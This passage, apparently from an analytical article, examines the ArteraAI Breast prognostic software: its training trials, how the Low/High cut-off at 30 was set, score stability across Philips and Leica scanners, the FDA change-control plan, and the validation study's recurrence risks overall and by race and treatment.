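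Artera later changed this part of the design. *A Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Model to Guide Use of Whole-Pelvic Radiation Therapy* (Sayan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer prostate model that uses a neural network to combine the image features with three clinical facts. The prostate software that the FDA authorised analyses only images and prints any clinical facts on the report. Artera has used three designs for prostate cancer, so the 2022 paper is a poor basis for guessing the details of the breast model.

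Whichever method Artera chose for breast cancer, the report gives the doctor only the final score, such as 27, without showing how much of it came from the image and how much from the patient's age, tumour size and lymph nodes. With decision trees or a neural network, there may be no clean way to separate the two, because the effect of tumour size can depend on what the tissue looks like.

The network seems to detect more about risk than the tumour's grade. Kates-Harbeck, Kreipe and Gluz tested this in 2024 with an earlier research model that Artera's platform had produced from two German trials. They compared patients whose tumours had the same grade, using only the image part of the score. Among grade 2 tumours, and separately among grade 3 tumours, the hazard ratio for distant recurrence was about 1.5 for each standard deviation of the image score. One standard deviation is roughly the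 difference between an average patient and one in the top sixth.

They concluded that the model had found new features with value beyond grade. That may be right, but grade has only three levels, and grade 2 tumours vary a lot. A network that measured the same qualities as a pathologist, only on a finer scale, would produce the same result. This matters less to doctors than to biologists, because doctors could also use a finer version of grade.

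### The patients behind the model

Artera developed the breast model with slides from six trials designed to compare treatments. The West German Study Group ran ADAPT and PlanB, and the Austrian Breast and Colorectal Cancer Study Group ran ABCSG-6. The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP), an American research group, ran the other three.

| Trial | Enrolment | Tissue | Patients with slide images | Main use |
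|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 2012–2019 | Biopsy | 4,475 | Training |
| PlanB | 2009–2017 | Resection | 2,872 | Training |
| NSABP B-34 | 2001–2004 | Resection | 2,485 | Training |
| ABCSG-6 | 1990–1996 | Resection | 1,144 | Training |
| NSABP B-14 | 1981–1988 | Resection | 3,830 | Setting the cut-off |
| NSABP B-39 | 2005–2013 | Resection | 1,747 | Setting the cut-off |

The development data left out some of these patients. The FDA puts the training set at 8,549 patients from the first four trials. Adding 2,188 from B-14 and 1,198 from B-39 brings the total to 11,935, with 997 distant metastases among them. The agency's reasons for exclusion include missing outcome data, cancers of the wrong receptor type and failed score calculations. The most exclusions came from B-14, probably because that trial compared tamoxifen with a placebo and the developers used only women who took tamoxifen.

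In a December 2025 conference abstract, the developers put the training set at 8,616 patients from the same four trials. Neither they nor the FDA has explained the difference of 67 patients, which is less than 1% of the total and could be due to a few late exclusions. The developers also held out 946 of the training trials' patients to check the model. The FDA's total adds up only if the 8,549 include those patients, in which case Artera fitted the model to about 7,600 people.

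ADAPT, the largest of the four training trials with 41% of their patients, supplied biopsies, although the FDA cleared the software only for surgical resection specimens. Many ADAPT patients took endocrine therapy for a few weeks before surgery, so only their biopsies showed the untreated tumour. A needle biopsy is a core of tissue a millimetre or two wide, and it often misses the tumour's edge. A single patch of cancer looks much the same in both kinds of specimen, so most of what the network learned from biopsies should apply to surgical specimens. But the mixture of tissue across a whole slide is different, which could affect any step that combines patches. The validation study used only surgical specimens, so its results already reflect any harm from training on biopsies.

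The trials also differ in how much data they provide on late recurrence. The last ADAPT patients enrolled in 2019 and could have had at most about seven years of follow-up when Artera applied to the FDA. The training data on metastases in years eight to ten must therefore have come mainly from the older trials, whose patients received older treatments. This is a weakness because breast cancer often returns late, but it is hard to avoid, since recently treated patients cannot yet have ten years of follow-up.

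B-14 is the extreme case because its patients enrolled between 1981 and 1988. Hospitals did not routinely test for HER2 then, and the developers excluded only patients with confirmed HER2-positive cancer, so some of the remaining women probably had HER2-positive cancers, which the software isn't meant for. The FDA's table also lists no tumour grade for any B-14 patient. Artera used this trial to set the cut-off, not to train the model, which limits the effect of these gaps in the data. The percentages on the report come from people diagnosed between 2006 and 2019, so the high recurrence rates of the 1980s don't inflate them.

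The FDA's table gives no race data for the three European trials, which account for 77% of the patients with images in the four training trials. The other training trial, B-34, included 169 Black patients, the only people known to be Black from whom the model could have learned. There may have been others in Germany and Austria, but probably not many. Race isn't an input to the software, but it could still matter if tumours differ on average between groups in ways that the network had little chance to learn. The training data can't settle whether they do, and the validation study included too few African American patients (140) to settle it either.

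### Why the line falls at 30

Once Artera had a final version of the model, it chose the cut-off between Low and High using data from 4,332 patients with N0 or N1 disease: the 946 held out from the training trials, the 2,188 from B-14 and the 1,198 from B-39. The developers had already fixed the raw score and checked how well it ranked patients in B-14 and B-39, so choosing the cut-off could not change the ranking.

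In their conference abstract, the developers say they searched for the cut-offs that gave the largest difference between groups in **restricted mean survival time**, which here is the average number of years, out of the first ten, that patients remain free of distant metastasis. Suppose the cancer spreads at year five in 2 of 100 patients in one group and in 10 of 100 in another. The averages are 9.9 and 9.5 years, a difference of 0.4 years. The computer tries many cut-offs and keeps those that make this difference largest.

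On its own, such a search might separate a tiny group of patients at very high risk from everyone else, which would be of little use in a clinic. The developers therefore applied "clinically guided constraints", which they did not specify. The FDA adds that the choice was meant to leave enough patients in each group for later studies and to make the groups easy to interpret.

Artera has not published any argument that chemotherapy or a longer course of endocrine therapy becomes worthwhile at a score of 30, so the Low and High labels are not instructions to withhold or give treatment.

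The search originally produced three groups:

| Group | Share of the 4,332 patients | Distant metastasis within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 65.5% | 4.5% |
| Intermediate | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| High | 24.0% | 16.4% |

The cleared software has only two risk groups. Artera says the current high-risk group in its laboratory-developed test combines the original intermediate and high groups. The cleared version almost certainly does the same. Merging those groups would have classed 34.5% of the 4,332 patients as high-risk, close to the 34.9% rated High in the FDA study.

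Neither Artera nor the FDA gives a reason for the merger. One reason may be that an intermediate group of 10.5% would have contained only about 130 of the 1,271 patients in the validation study, too few to estimate ten-year risk precisely. Two groups are also easier to act on, since a middle result often doesn't help doctor and patient decide what to do. The FDA evidently had no objection in principle to three groups, since it had already accepted them for the prostate software.

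Artera (2025) gave a different figure for the Low group, 68%, in its announcement of the conference results. The notes to its laboratory test also give 68%, for patients from B-14 and B-39 alone. The figures probably differ because Artera's leaves out the 946 patients from the training trials.

The Low group's ten-year risk was 4.5% in the patients used to set the cut-off and 2.8% in the validation study. Chance may explain some of the difference, and half of the patients used to set the cut-off came from a 1980s trial, before aromatase inhibitors and other improvements in care. A Low result can therefore mean different risks in different populations, and the percentages on a report will best fit patients whose treatment resembles that in the validation study.

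Merging the upper groups also made the High category very broad. Patients with scores of 31 and 65 get the same label, although their reports show ten-year rates of 13.1% and 27.7%.

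## Does the same tumour get the same score on another day or scanner?

The algorithm is locked, so ArteraAI Breast should give the same image file the same score every time. But two scans of one glass slide rarely produce identical files. Focus can vary from day to day, and scanners from different makers differ in colour, sharpness and file compression. The software calculates its score from the pixels, so these differences can change the score even when a pathologist would see the same tumour in both images.

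### Fifty tumours, thirty scans each

Artera measured this with 50 specimens. According to the FDA, three American laboratories scanned them on both cleared scanner models, once a day on five non-consecutive days. That gave 15 readings per specimen on the Philips scanner and 15 on the Leica, or 1,500 in all. Each laboratory had a single operator. The tumours ranged from 2 millimetres to 7.2 centimetres across, and six specimens had scores close to the cut-off.

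The FDA reports the spread of the readings as a **coefficient of variation**, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. If a specimen's readings average 40 and typically fall about one point from that, the coefficient is roughly 2.5%. Across the 50 specimens, the coefficient ranged from 0.4% to 8.4% on the Philips scanner and from 0.4% to 4.7% on the Leica.

These percentages are a poor guide to whether a patient's label might change, because that depends on the score's distance from 30 in points. The 8.4% comes from the specimen with the lowest average score, 10.5. Its standard deviation was only 0.9 points, and all 15 of its readings were Low. Another tumour varied twice as much in points but had a coefficient of 4.3%, because its average was higher, at 43.9. The median standard deviation was about 0.6 points on the Philips scanner and 0.4 on the Leica, which is small compared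 with the range of scores among the validation patients, 6 to 68.

Scores probably vary more in ordinary practice than these figures suggest, because the study, as the FDA describes it, repeated only the scanning. It didn't test the effect of cutting a fresh slice from the tumour, staining it in another laboratory, or having a second pathologist choose the slides, all of which can change the image. The patient's age, tumour size and lymph node status presumably also stayed the same, so only the part of the score that comes from the image could change.

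### Where the label changes

On the Philips scanner, 47 of the 50 specimens got the same label in all 15 readings, and on the Leica, 48 did. The exceptions had average scores between 30.4 and 33.3, just above the cut-off. Of the 750 readings on each scanner, 10 on the Philips and 9 on the Leica differed from the specimen's usual label.

Specimen 25 was the least stable. Its score averaged 30.4 on the Philips scanner, with 8 readings (53%) Low and 7 (47%) High. The result depended heavily on the site. The first site got Low three times out of five, the second got Low all five times, and the third got High all five times. The standard deviation was about 0.5 points within a site and 1.2 between sites. If a patient's hospital had rescanned this slide, it would probably have got the same result, which the patient could have taken as confirmation, even though another hospital with the same model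 of scanner consistently got the opposite result.

Scores just below 30 were steadier than scores just above it. The five Philips specimens that averaged between 27.8 and 28.4 had standard deviations of 0.5 points or less, and none of their 75 readings was High. The three that averaged between 30.4 and 33.3 had standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.7. The pattern was much the same on the Leica scanner. This may be because the model's output changes fastest in the low 30s, so a small difference in the image has a larger effect there. But there were few specimens, and none on the Philips scanner averaged between 28.4 and 30.4, the range where an unstable Low result would be most likely.

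### From one scanner to the other

The FDA's coefficients describe each scanner separately, so they don't measure any difference between the two. The agency also lists every specimen's average score on each scanner, in two tables numbered 1 to 50. A given number very probably refers to the same specimen in both tables, although the FDA doesn't say so. The Philips table is sorted by score, and the Leica scores follow nearly the same order, as they would if both tables used the same numbering.

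If that inference is right, the table shows how both scanners scored specimen 25, which split almost evenly on the Philips, and the next five specimens above it in Philips order:

| Specimen | Philips average | Philips readings called Low | Leica average | Leica readings called Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.4 | 8 of 15 | 33.6 | 0 of 15 |
| 26 | 31.6 | 2 of 15 | 28.3 | 15 of 15 |
| 27 | 33.3 | 1 of 15 | 29.3 | 15 of 15 |
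| 28 | 36.1 | 0 of 15 | 31.4 | 3 of 15 |
| 29 | 36.2 | 0 of 15 | 38.5 | 0 of 15 |
| 30 | 39.7 | 0 of 15 | 31.0 | 6 of 15 |

Specimens 25, 26 and 27 change category between scanners. Specimen 27 is the clearest case, with 14 of 15 readings High on the Philips scanner and all 15 Low on the Leica. That patient's report would give a ten-year risk of 13.1% from a typical Philips scan and 3.5% from a Leica scan of the same tissue. Specimen 30 stays in its usual category but drops by nearly nine points between scanners, far more than it varied on either scanner alone.

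Three changes among 50 specimens can't be used to estimate how often patients' risk categories would change, because the number is small and the specimens weren't a random sample. Even if the row numbers don't match specimens between scanners, at least one specimen must have changed category, since the Philips scanner put 25 in the Low group and the Leica put 26.

Leica scores were about 1.4 points lower than Philips scores on average. This difference doesn't depend on matching the rows either, provided both scanners read the same 50 specimens. When the rows are matched, 39 of the 50 specimens scored lower on the Leica, including all 13 that scored above 50 on the Philips.

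A small upward shift of this kind would change more patients' risk group than a downward one. In Artera's validation study of 1,271 patients, 364 scored between 25 and 30, and 341 scored between 30 and 50. If patients were spread evenly within each band, raising every score by one point would move about 70 of them from Low to High, while lowering every score by one point would move fewer than 20 from High to Low. The FDA's summary doesn't identify the scanner used for the validation images, so it is unclear whether Philips or Leica scores fit the printed percentages better.

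Other pathology models behave similarly. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues scanned slides from 384 breast cancer patients at a Stockholm hospital on five scanners, including a Philips Ultra Fast. They then predicted tumour grade and receptor status with each of 14 networks that turn image patches into numbers. The AUC, which measures how well the predictions rank patients, was mostly similar across scanners. But the predicted probabilities shifted, so a fixed cut-off could classify the same patient differently depending on the scanner. Two scanners of the same Hamamatsu model gave closely matching results.

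The study didn't test Artera's software or predict metastasis, so it can't show how large Artera's problem is. But it makes the row-by-row reading more believable, because the scores in Artera's two tables also shifted while largely keeping their ranking.

*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared the grades AI gave the same prostate slides when they were scanned on Hamamatsu, Leica and Grundium machines. Most slides got the same grade on all three, and most of the differences were a single step. The underlying numbers may still have shifted between scanners, because a grade has only a few levels and a modest shift changes it only when the tumour is near a boundary. Artera's Low and High labels are stable for most specimens for the same reason.

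### What to make of a 29 or a 31

A doctor should read scores of 29 and 31 as nearly the same result, because several specimens' scores changed by more than two points when the scanner changed. The two scores look very different because the printed percentages jump at the cut-off.

Scores near 30 will be fairly common. About one in seven of the validation patients scored within two points of it, assuming again that scores were spread evenly within each band.

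On repeat scans with the same Leica scanner, a score near 31 changed category more often than a score near 29. The only specimen that averaged close to 29, at 29.3, was Low in all 15 readings, while the one that averaged 31.0 was Low in 6 of 15. Results are less predictable when the scanner changes. Four specimens averaged between 27.8 and 29.3 on the Leica, and two of them were usually High on the Philips, if the row numbers refer to the same specimens for both scanners. A Leica score of 29 may therefore be less reassuring than a Philips score of 29, although four specimens are far too few to justify a correction.

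Rescanning the slide in the same laboratory will catch a blurred or faulty scan but may repeat that laboratory's bias. The doctor would learn more about how stable the risk label is by having the slide scanned on the other scanner model. If the two results disagree, nothing published shows which one predicts metastasis better, and choosing the preferred result would be a mistake.

These differences in score matter only if they could change the treatment decision. The label makes no difference for a patient who would refuse chemotherapy even at a 13% risk, or want it even at 4%. If the choice depends on whether she is Low or High, a score of 29 or 31 isn't enough to decide, and the doctor has to rely more on the tumour's grade, the strength of its hormone receptors or a gene-expression test. In its review of Artera's prostate software, the FDA acknowledged that reporting a risk as too high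 or too low could lead to the wrong treatment, but it was somewhat reassured that doctors are unlikely to decide on the test result alone.

### Adding a scanner without a new application

Many hospitals own neither cleared scanner, so Artera has a commercial reason to add more. A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new 510(k), but a law passed in December 2022 lets a company submit a **predetermined change control plan** with its application. The plan describes specific future changes and how the company will test them. The FDA reviews it along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without applying again.

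Artera already had such a plan for its prostate software, which started with only the Philips scanner. The breast plan covers additional scanners and their file formats, and each new scanner must already have its own FDA clearance. The FDA lists three pieces of software that Artera may alter:

- the upload page, to offer the new scanner as a choice
- the back end, to check the identifying data in the new scanner's files
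- the image converter, if the files need converting into the format that the AI engine expects

Before adding a scanner, Artera must put it through the same validation process it used for the Philips scanner and meet acceptance criteria set in advance. It must also show that the update doesn't affect the scanners already in use. It then adds the new scanner to the product's labelling.

The FDA hasn't published the acceptance criteria. A scanner could give consistent scores, with a tiny coefficient of variation, and still score every tumour three points too low. A good criterion would therefore limit the difference from the existing scanners as well as the spread on the new one, particularly for scores around 30. The original clearance suggests that the agency tolerates some difference, since it accepted the Leica scanner even though its scores averaged about 1.4 points below those from the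 Philips. Success on two scanners also doesn't guarantee success on a third. *UWarp* (2025) examined a different breast cancer model, which predicts the response to chemotherapy before surgery, on 50 samples scanned five times each. Some pairs of scanners agreed noticeably better than others.

Artera's plan doesn't let the company retrain the model, because retraining isn't among the changes it lists. The FDA doesn't forbid retraining in general. An earlier version of its current guidance on such plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lists retraining on new data and adding new makes or models of scanner as kinds of change that a plan may include. A company has to specify each kind it wants and explain how it will test it.

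It makes sense to treat a new scanner differently from a retrained model. The new scanner's images go to the same model, so Artera can compare the resulting scores with those it already has for the same slides. A retrained model would produce different scores, and the cut-off of 30 and the percentages on the report were based on the old ones. Artera would need to show again, in patients with years of follow-up, that the new scores separate low from high risk.

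The restriction also rules out training the model to be less sensitive to the scanner, which may be the best remedy for scanner differences. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni and colleagues (2025) reduced the differences this way by adding a term to the training process. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes another method, training on matching patches of tissue from several scanners and stains. Either method would change the model itself, so it would fall outside Artera's plan.

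A significant change outside the plan would probably need a new application. The FDA warned Artera in its clearance letter that failing to submit a required application would make the software "adulterated" and "misbranded", meaning the company could not legally sell it. For changes within the plan, FDA guidance recommends that companies update the labelling with a summary of current performance and the data behind the change. A hospital that buys a newly added scanner could look there for a comparison with the Philips and Leica scores.

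## How well did the test separate low from high risk in the FDA study?

To test how well the scores predict whether a cancer will spread, Artera ran the finished software on stored slides from 1,271 patients treated years earlier and compared the scores with the patients' outcomes. The ten-year risk of distant metastasis was 2.8% in the Low group and 16.6% in the High group. The FDA's decision summary appears to be the only detailed public account of the study.

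### The patients

The patients came from three American sites, which the FDA doesn't name, and were diagnosed from 2006 to 2019. All had surgery and endocrine therapy. Artera left out people who had four or more affected lymph nodes, a tumour that had grown into the skin or chest wall, treatment before surgery, or another recent cancer. The remaining patients closely match the people for whom the FDA cleared the software.

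Most patients in the study had small cancers caught early. The median tumour was 13 millimetres across, 84% of patients had no spread to the lymph nodes (N0), and only 11% of the tumours with a recorded grade were grade 3. At least 23% of patients had chemotherapy, and only 201 were under 50.

Across the whole study, the ten-year risk of distant metastasis was 7.6%. For a rough comparison, the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group reported rates of 7.3% with clear nodes (N0) and 14.7% with one to three affected nodes (N1) among women who entered trials in the 2000s. At those rates, this study's mix of N0 and N1 patients would have a risk of about 8.5%. More recent patients should do slightly better, so 7.6% is believable, and the hospital records probably didn't miss a large share of the metastases.

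One site supplied 1,031 of the patients, or 81%. The other two supplied 186 and 54. If cancers spread at the average rate at the two smaller sites, those sites contributed only about 14 of the study's 72 metastases. That is too few to show whether the test works equally well there, and the FDA gives no results by site. The percentages on every patient's report therefore mainly describe patients from one institution, which has its own slide preparation and treatment practices. The smaller sites' records may also have been less complete. The FDA lists the type of operation as "other/unknown" for 186 patients, the same number that the second-largest site supplied, though that could be a coincidence.

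### Low against High

| Group | Patients | Metastases by year 5 | 5-year risk (95% interval) | Metastases by year 10 | 10-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 827 (65%) | 7 | 0.9% (0.4–1.8%) | 15 | 2.8% (1.6–4.7%) |
| High | 444 (35%) | 38 | 8.7% (6.4–11.8%) | 57 | 16.6% (12.8–21.5%) |
| All | 1,271 | 45 | 3.6% (2.7–4.8%) | 72 | 7.6% (6.0–9.7%) |

Chance can't explain a difference of this size, since the intervals for the two groups are far apart at five and ten years. The FDA compared each group with the average for all patients and called the differences statistically and clinically significant.

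The High group's risk was nearly ten times the Low group's at five years and six times at ten years. Among patients who reached year five without metastasis, the High group's risk over the next five years was about four and a half times the Low group's. This decline could easily be chance, because the later period contains only 8 metastases in the Low group and 19 in the High group. If it is real, the software may detect fast-moving cancers better than dormant ones. Tumour size, one of its inputs, also predicts late recurrence less well than early recurrence.

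### A thousand patients

The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of people. If 1,000 patients like those in the study took the test, the results over ten years would be roughly these:

| | Low | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant metastasis | 18 | 58 | 76 |
| No distant metastasis | 633 | 291 | 924 |
| Total | 651 | 349 | 1,000 |

Five in six patients labeled High stay free of metastasis. Their risk is about twice the average, and the average is fairly low.

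Some cancers in the Low group also spread. The Low group accounts for 18 of the 76 metastases (24%) by these estimates, and 15 of 72 (21%) by the study's raw count. Each Low patient has a small risk, but the Low group is nearly twice the size of the High group.

Almost a third of the patients whose cancer never spread (291 of 924) got a High result. Every patient in the study took endocrine therapy, and at least 44% of the High group also had chemotherapy. Treatment may have prevented metastasis in some of the 291, so it would be unfair to count all of their results as errors.

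### The four score bands

The four score bands behind the report's percentages had these results:

| Score | Patients | 5-year risk (95% interval) | 10-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 463 | 0.4% (0.1–1.7%) | 2.1% (0.9–4.9%) |
| 25 to 30 | 364 | 1.4% (0.6–3.4%) | 3.5% (1.8–6.9%) |
| Above 30, below 50 | 341 | 6.6% (4.4–9.9%) | 13.1% (9.2–18.6%) |
| 50 to 68 | 103 | 15.6% (9.8–24.1%) | 27.7% (19.0–39.3%) |

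Risk rises with each score band, which suggests that the score is more informative than the two labels. The evidence is good at the upper end, where a patient who scores 55 has about twice the ten-year risk of one who scores 40, and the intervals for the two bands don't overlap. Within the Low group, the intervals overlap so much that the difference between 2.1% and 3.5% may be due to chance.

The FDA's chart of these bands also covers scores above 70. A patient who scores that high gets the top band's percentages, with a note that those percentages come from people who scored 50 to 68.

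Based on the bands, if the cut-off were 25 instead of 30, the Low group in the example of 1,000 patients would contain about 8 metastases instead of 18. But 286 more people would get a High result, and about 276 of them would stay free of metastasis. The lower cut-off would be a poor choice if doctors gave all those people chemotherapy, but perhaps a reasonable one if they only followed them more closely.

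The FDA's summary gives no AUC or C-index, the usual measures of how well a test ranks patients. A rough AUC calculated from the risk bands is about 0.80 at five years and 0.76 at ten. The full score would probably have a slightly higher AUC, because this calculation treats everyone in a band as tied. These figures aren't comparable to the C-index of 0.631 that Joseph Sparano's team found for Oncotype DX, because the two studies enrolled different patients and the measures differ.

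### Years six to ten

Of the 827 patients classed as Low risk, 15 (1.8%) had a recorded metastasis, but the ten-year estimate is 2.8% because some patients weren't followed for the full ten years. Nearly all of the difference arises after year five. At five years, the raw rate (7 of 827, or 0.8%) is almost the same as the estimate (0.9%), so Artera must have followed nearly everyone for that long.

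By a rough calculation, the second five years have about half the data they would have had with full follow-up. About 820 Low patients reached year five without metastasis, and 8 of them had one in the next five years. If all 820 had been followed throughout, that would be a risk of about 1%. The published estimates imply 1.9%, which is what 8 metastases would give among about 420 patients. The same calculation for the High group gives the equivalent of about 220 patients instead of about 405.

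This matters because more than half of the risk, 4.0 of the 7.6 percentage points, falls in the second five years, but only 27 of the 72 recorded metastases occurred then.

The Kaplan–Meier method accounts for missing follow-up by assuming that patients who leave observation have the same future risk as those who stay. That is probably close to true for patients whose follow-up is short only because they were diagnosed recently. It is less likely to hold for patients who moved to another hospital, because the first hospital may never record a metastasis found elsewhere. Each late metastasis missed in the Low group would lower the ten-year risk estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point. Five missed cases would mean a true risk of about 4%, still low but noticeably higher than Artera reports.

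Deaths from other causes probably push the estimate the other way. The usual method treats a patient who dies of a heart attack as if she had left the study, so it estimates the risk of metastasis if nobody died of anything else. The chance that an 85-year-old woman's cancer will spread before she dies of something else is lower than the printed percentage suggests. The study included patients as old as 94, and the FDA's text doesn't explain how Artera handled deaths from other causes.

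### Whether the percentages are right

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) distinguish discrimination from calibration. **Discrimination** is how well the predictions separate people who have the outcome from people who don't, and **calibration** is how closely the predicted risk matches the observed risk.

The FDA study is good evidence that the test separates low from high risk, but it couldn't show whether the report's percentages are accurate for other patients, because they were calculated from the same 1,271 patients and so necessarily match their outcomes. Testing the percentages would require a new group of patients, to see whether, for example, about 13% of those who score between 30 and 50 have a metastasis within ten years.

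The closest thing to such a check is a comparison with the patients whose data Artera used to set the cut-off. The Low and High groups were further apart in the FDA study (2.8% and 16.6%) than in that earlier group (4.5% and about 15%, after merging its upper two risk groups). This is unusual, because prediction models tend to do worse on new patients than on those used to develop them. Half of the earlier patients came from NSABP B-14, where nearly everyone was N0, so they would be more alike and harder to separate. Chance may also have widened the gap, since both earlier figures lie within the FDA study's confidence intervals.

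Artera's study had only 72 metastases, which limits any conclusion about exact risks. Riley and colleagues cite common rules of thumb that call for at least 100 events (here, metastases) to estimate overall measures such as the AUC, and at least 200 to draw a calibration curve. They regard these rules as only a starting point, and *External validation of clinical prediction models* reports that even 100 or 200 events can give imprecise results, especially for calibration.

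Riley and colleagues used simulations to show how misleading a small study can be. They took a model for predicting deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, assumed its predictions were exactly right, and generated 100 imaginary studies of 100 patients each. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. Artera's study is far larger overall, and its 72 events are plenty to show that High patients fare worse than Low ones. But when the FDA divides the patients by race or treatment, some of the groups are smaller than Riley's simulated studies.

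### White and African American patients

| Group | Patients | Metastases by year 10 | 5-year risk | 10-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Low | 718 | 13 | 0.9% | 2.8% (1.6–5.1%) |
| White, High | 351 | 52 | 9.7% | 20.1% (15.3–26.3%) |
| African American, Low | 77 | 2 | 1.4% | 3.2% (0.8–12.3%) |
| African American, High | 63 | 4 | 6.4% | 6.4% (2.4–16.1%) |

Among patients rated High risk, the ten-year risk was three times as high for White patients as for African American patients. If that difference is real, the reports badly overstate the risk for African American patients in this group. An African American woman with a score of 40 would read that her ten-year risk is 13.1% when it might be half that, and she might accept chemotherapy that she would otherwise refuse.

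The evidence for this is weak, because the 6.4% is based on only four metastases among 63 people. All four occurred in the first five years, when the two groups' risks were not so different. The gap opened later because the study recorded no metastases in African American High patients between years five and ten, when about three would have been expected at the White patients' rate. That is unusual, but not extraordinary in a table with this many comparisons, and it would be even less unusual if fewer of these patients had long follow-up.

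The confidence interval makes the ten-year figure look more certain than it is. The interval is 2.4% to 16.1%, the same as at five years. Under the standard formula, it changes only when a metastasis occurs, so it would be the same whether 50 or 5 of the 63 patients were still under observation in year nine.

Other research gives reason to doubt that African American patients have the lower risk. In the Carolina Breast Cancer Study, Black women with HR-positive, HER2-negative cancer had a recurrence rate 81% higher than White women's, and 42% higher after adjustment for clinical differences, according to *Outcomes of Hormone-Receptor Positive, HER2-Negative Breast Cancers by Race*. The racial gap was widest among women whose tumours a gene-expression test classed as high risk, whereas Artera's study found lower risk for African American patients in its high-risk group. That paper counted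 all recurrences and Artera's study counted only distant ones, but this difference seems unlikely to reverse the result.

*Racial disparity in pro-metastatic tumor microenvironment in treatment naïve breast cancer* gives some support for the timing. It found that oestrogen receptor-positive, HER2-negative cancer recurred earlier in Black patients than in White patients, at a median of 30 months against 51. If that holds generally, a group of African American patients would have more of its metastases before year five. With only four events, however, almost any pattern would fit.

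The software rated 45% of the African American patients High, compared with 33% of the White patients. Oncotype DX shows a smaller difference in the same direction. *Racial/ethnic differences in 21-gene recurrence score and survival* reports that, among 140,133 women in a national cancer database, Black women had 19% higher odds than non-Hispanic White women of a Recurrence Score of 26 or more, after adjustment for other factors. So the higher share of High results may reflect a real difference in the tumours. The score could also be too high for African American patients, and the low number of metastases in Artera's study is weak evidence of this.

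A study of Oncotype DX shows how unstable results from groups of this size can be. Abou Zeidane, Hauk and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic consistency of oncotype DX® molecular assay across racial groups*, followed 142 African American and 967 White women at a cancer centre in Ohio, almost the same numbers as in Artera's study. With the older definition of a high score (31 or above), 92.9% of the high-risk African American women were alive without recurrence at five years, compared with 86.9% of the high-risk White women. With a newer definition (26 or above), the figures were 81.4% and 90.0%. The order reversed even though the newer definition added only ten African American women to the high-risk group, raising it from 18 to 28.

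The FDA points out that High patients had a higher risk than Low patients in every racial group. Among African American patients, the ten-year risk was 6.4% for High patients and 3.2% for Low patients, but this difference is based on four metastases and two, and could easily be due to chance. So the study doesn't establish that the test separates low from high risk in African American patients. It probably does, since the same features of a tumour tend to matter in everyone, but we can only infer this from the other patients. The remaining 62 patients, 36 of them Asian American or Pacific Islander, had one metastasis in total.

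### Results by treatment

| Treatment | Low: patients | Low: 10-year risk (95% interval) | High: patients | High: 10-year risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrine therapy only | 622 | 2.8% (1.5–5.4%) | 210 | 12.4% (7.8–19.4%) |
| Any chemotherapy | 96 | 3.3% (1.1–9.9%) | 196 | 17.0% (11.9–24.0%) |
| Other or unknown | 109 | 2.6% (0.6–10.7%) | 38 | 44.5% (21.3–76.5%) |

In all three rows, patients classed as High had at least four times the risk of those classed as Low, so the overall separation is unlikely to come only from differences in treatment between the groups.

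The rows still can't show whether chemotherapy worked, because doctors chose who got it. They gave it to 44% of the patients the software later rated High and 12% of those it rated Low. In the table, the 196 High patients who had chemotherapy have a ten-year risk of 17.0%. Without it, their risk might have been 24%, which would mean chemotherapy cut it by almost a third, or it might have been 17.0% anyway, which would mean chemotherapy did nothing.

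The 44.5% in the last row is odd. It comes from 38 people, nearly all with unrecorded treatment, with nine metastases among them. Their risk was 17.6% at five years, and three later metastases raised it to 44.5%. Three metastases could raise it that much only if about nine patients were still under observation. Some patients may have had most of their care elsewhere and returned to the hospital only when something was wrong, which would make those still under observation sicker than the rest.

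These 38 patients make up 9% of the High group but had 16% of its metastases. Without them, the group's ten-year risk would be around 15% instead of 16.6%. The test would still separate the groups well, but the figures on patients' reports include these poorly documented patients.

### A study of old slides

It is reasonable to test this kind of software on old cases, because a study that started with new patients would need ten years to produce a ten-year result. Artera had already fixed the model and its cut-off using other patients, so it could not adjust either to make these results look better. Most of the training patients were Europeans in clinical trials, but the software still separated low from high risk among Americans in ordinary care, which is harder than doing so among trial patients held back from training.

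Treatment has changed since the study period. Doctors did not routinely give CDK4/6 inhibitors after surgery between 2006 and 2019, so a patient with a High result who takes one today may have a lower risk than her report shows. The doctors in the study never saw the scores, so the results can't show whether patients do better when their doctors use the test.

The FDA's summary breaks the results down only by race and treatment. It gives no separate figures for N0 and N1 patients, or for women under 50, whose decision about chemotherapy is often different. A doctor already knows that N1 patients have a higher risk, and would want to know how well the test separates patients with the same node status. The summary also doesn't report how well age, tumour size and lymph nodes would have separated these patients without the image.

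A study at the University of Alabama at Birmingham may answer some of these questions. Pawar (2026), in *Validation of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prognostic Model*, describes it as a review of records and slides, with distant recurrence or metastasis as the main outcome. It appears to be separate from the FDA study, since Pawar expected enrolment to finish in April 2026, after Artera had submitted its application. The median follow-up is ten years, so half the patients should have been followed for at least that long, and the study would be a much better test of Artera's percentages for years six to ten. Birmingham also has a large Black population, so the study could add to the 140 African American patients in the FDA's data. Pawar's abstract contains no results yet.

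## How much does the slide image add to age, tumour size and lymph nodes?

The FDA study can't show how much the slide image adds, because age, tumour size and lymph node status predict metastasis on their own. Node status alone could not have produced the FDA result. If affected nodes doubled the risk, as they did in the Trialists' Group's figures, and the software had put all 207 patients with affected nodes in the High group and filled the remaining places at random, the ten-year risk would have been about 10% in the High group and 6.5% in the Low group, instead of 16.6% and 2.8%. Tumour size and age would have widened that gap, but nobody has published by how much. To measure what the image adds, researchers have to build a second model from the clinical facts alone and run both models on the same patients.

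### The comparison in two American trials

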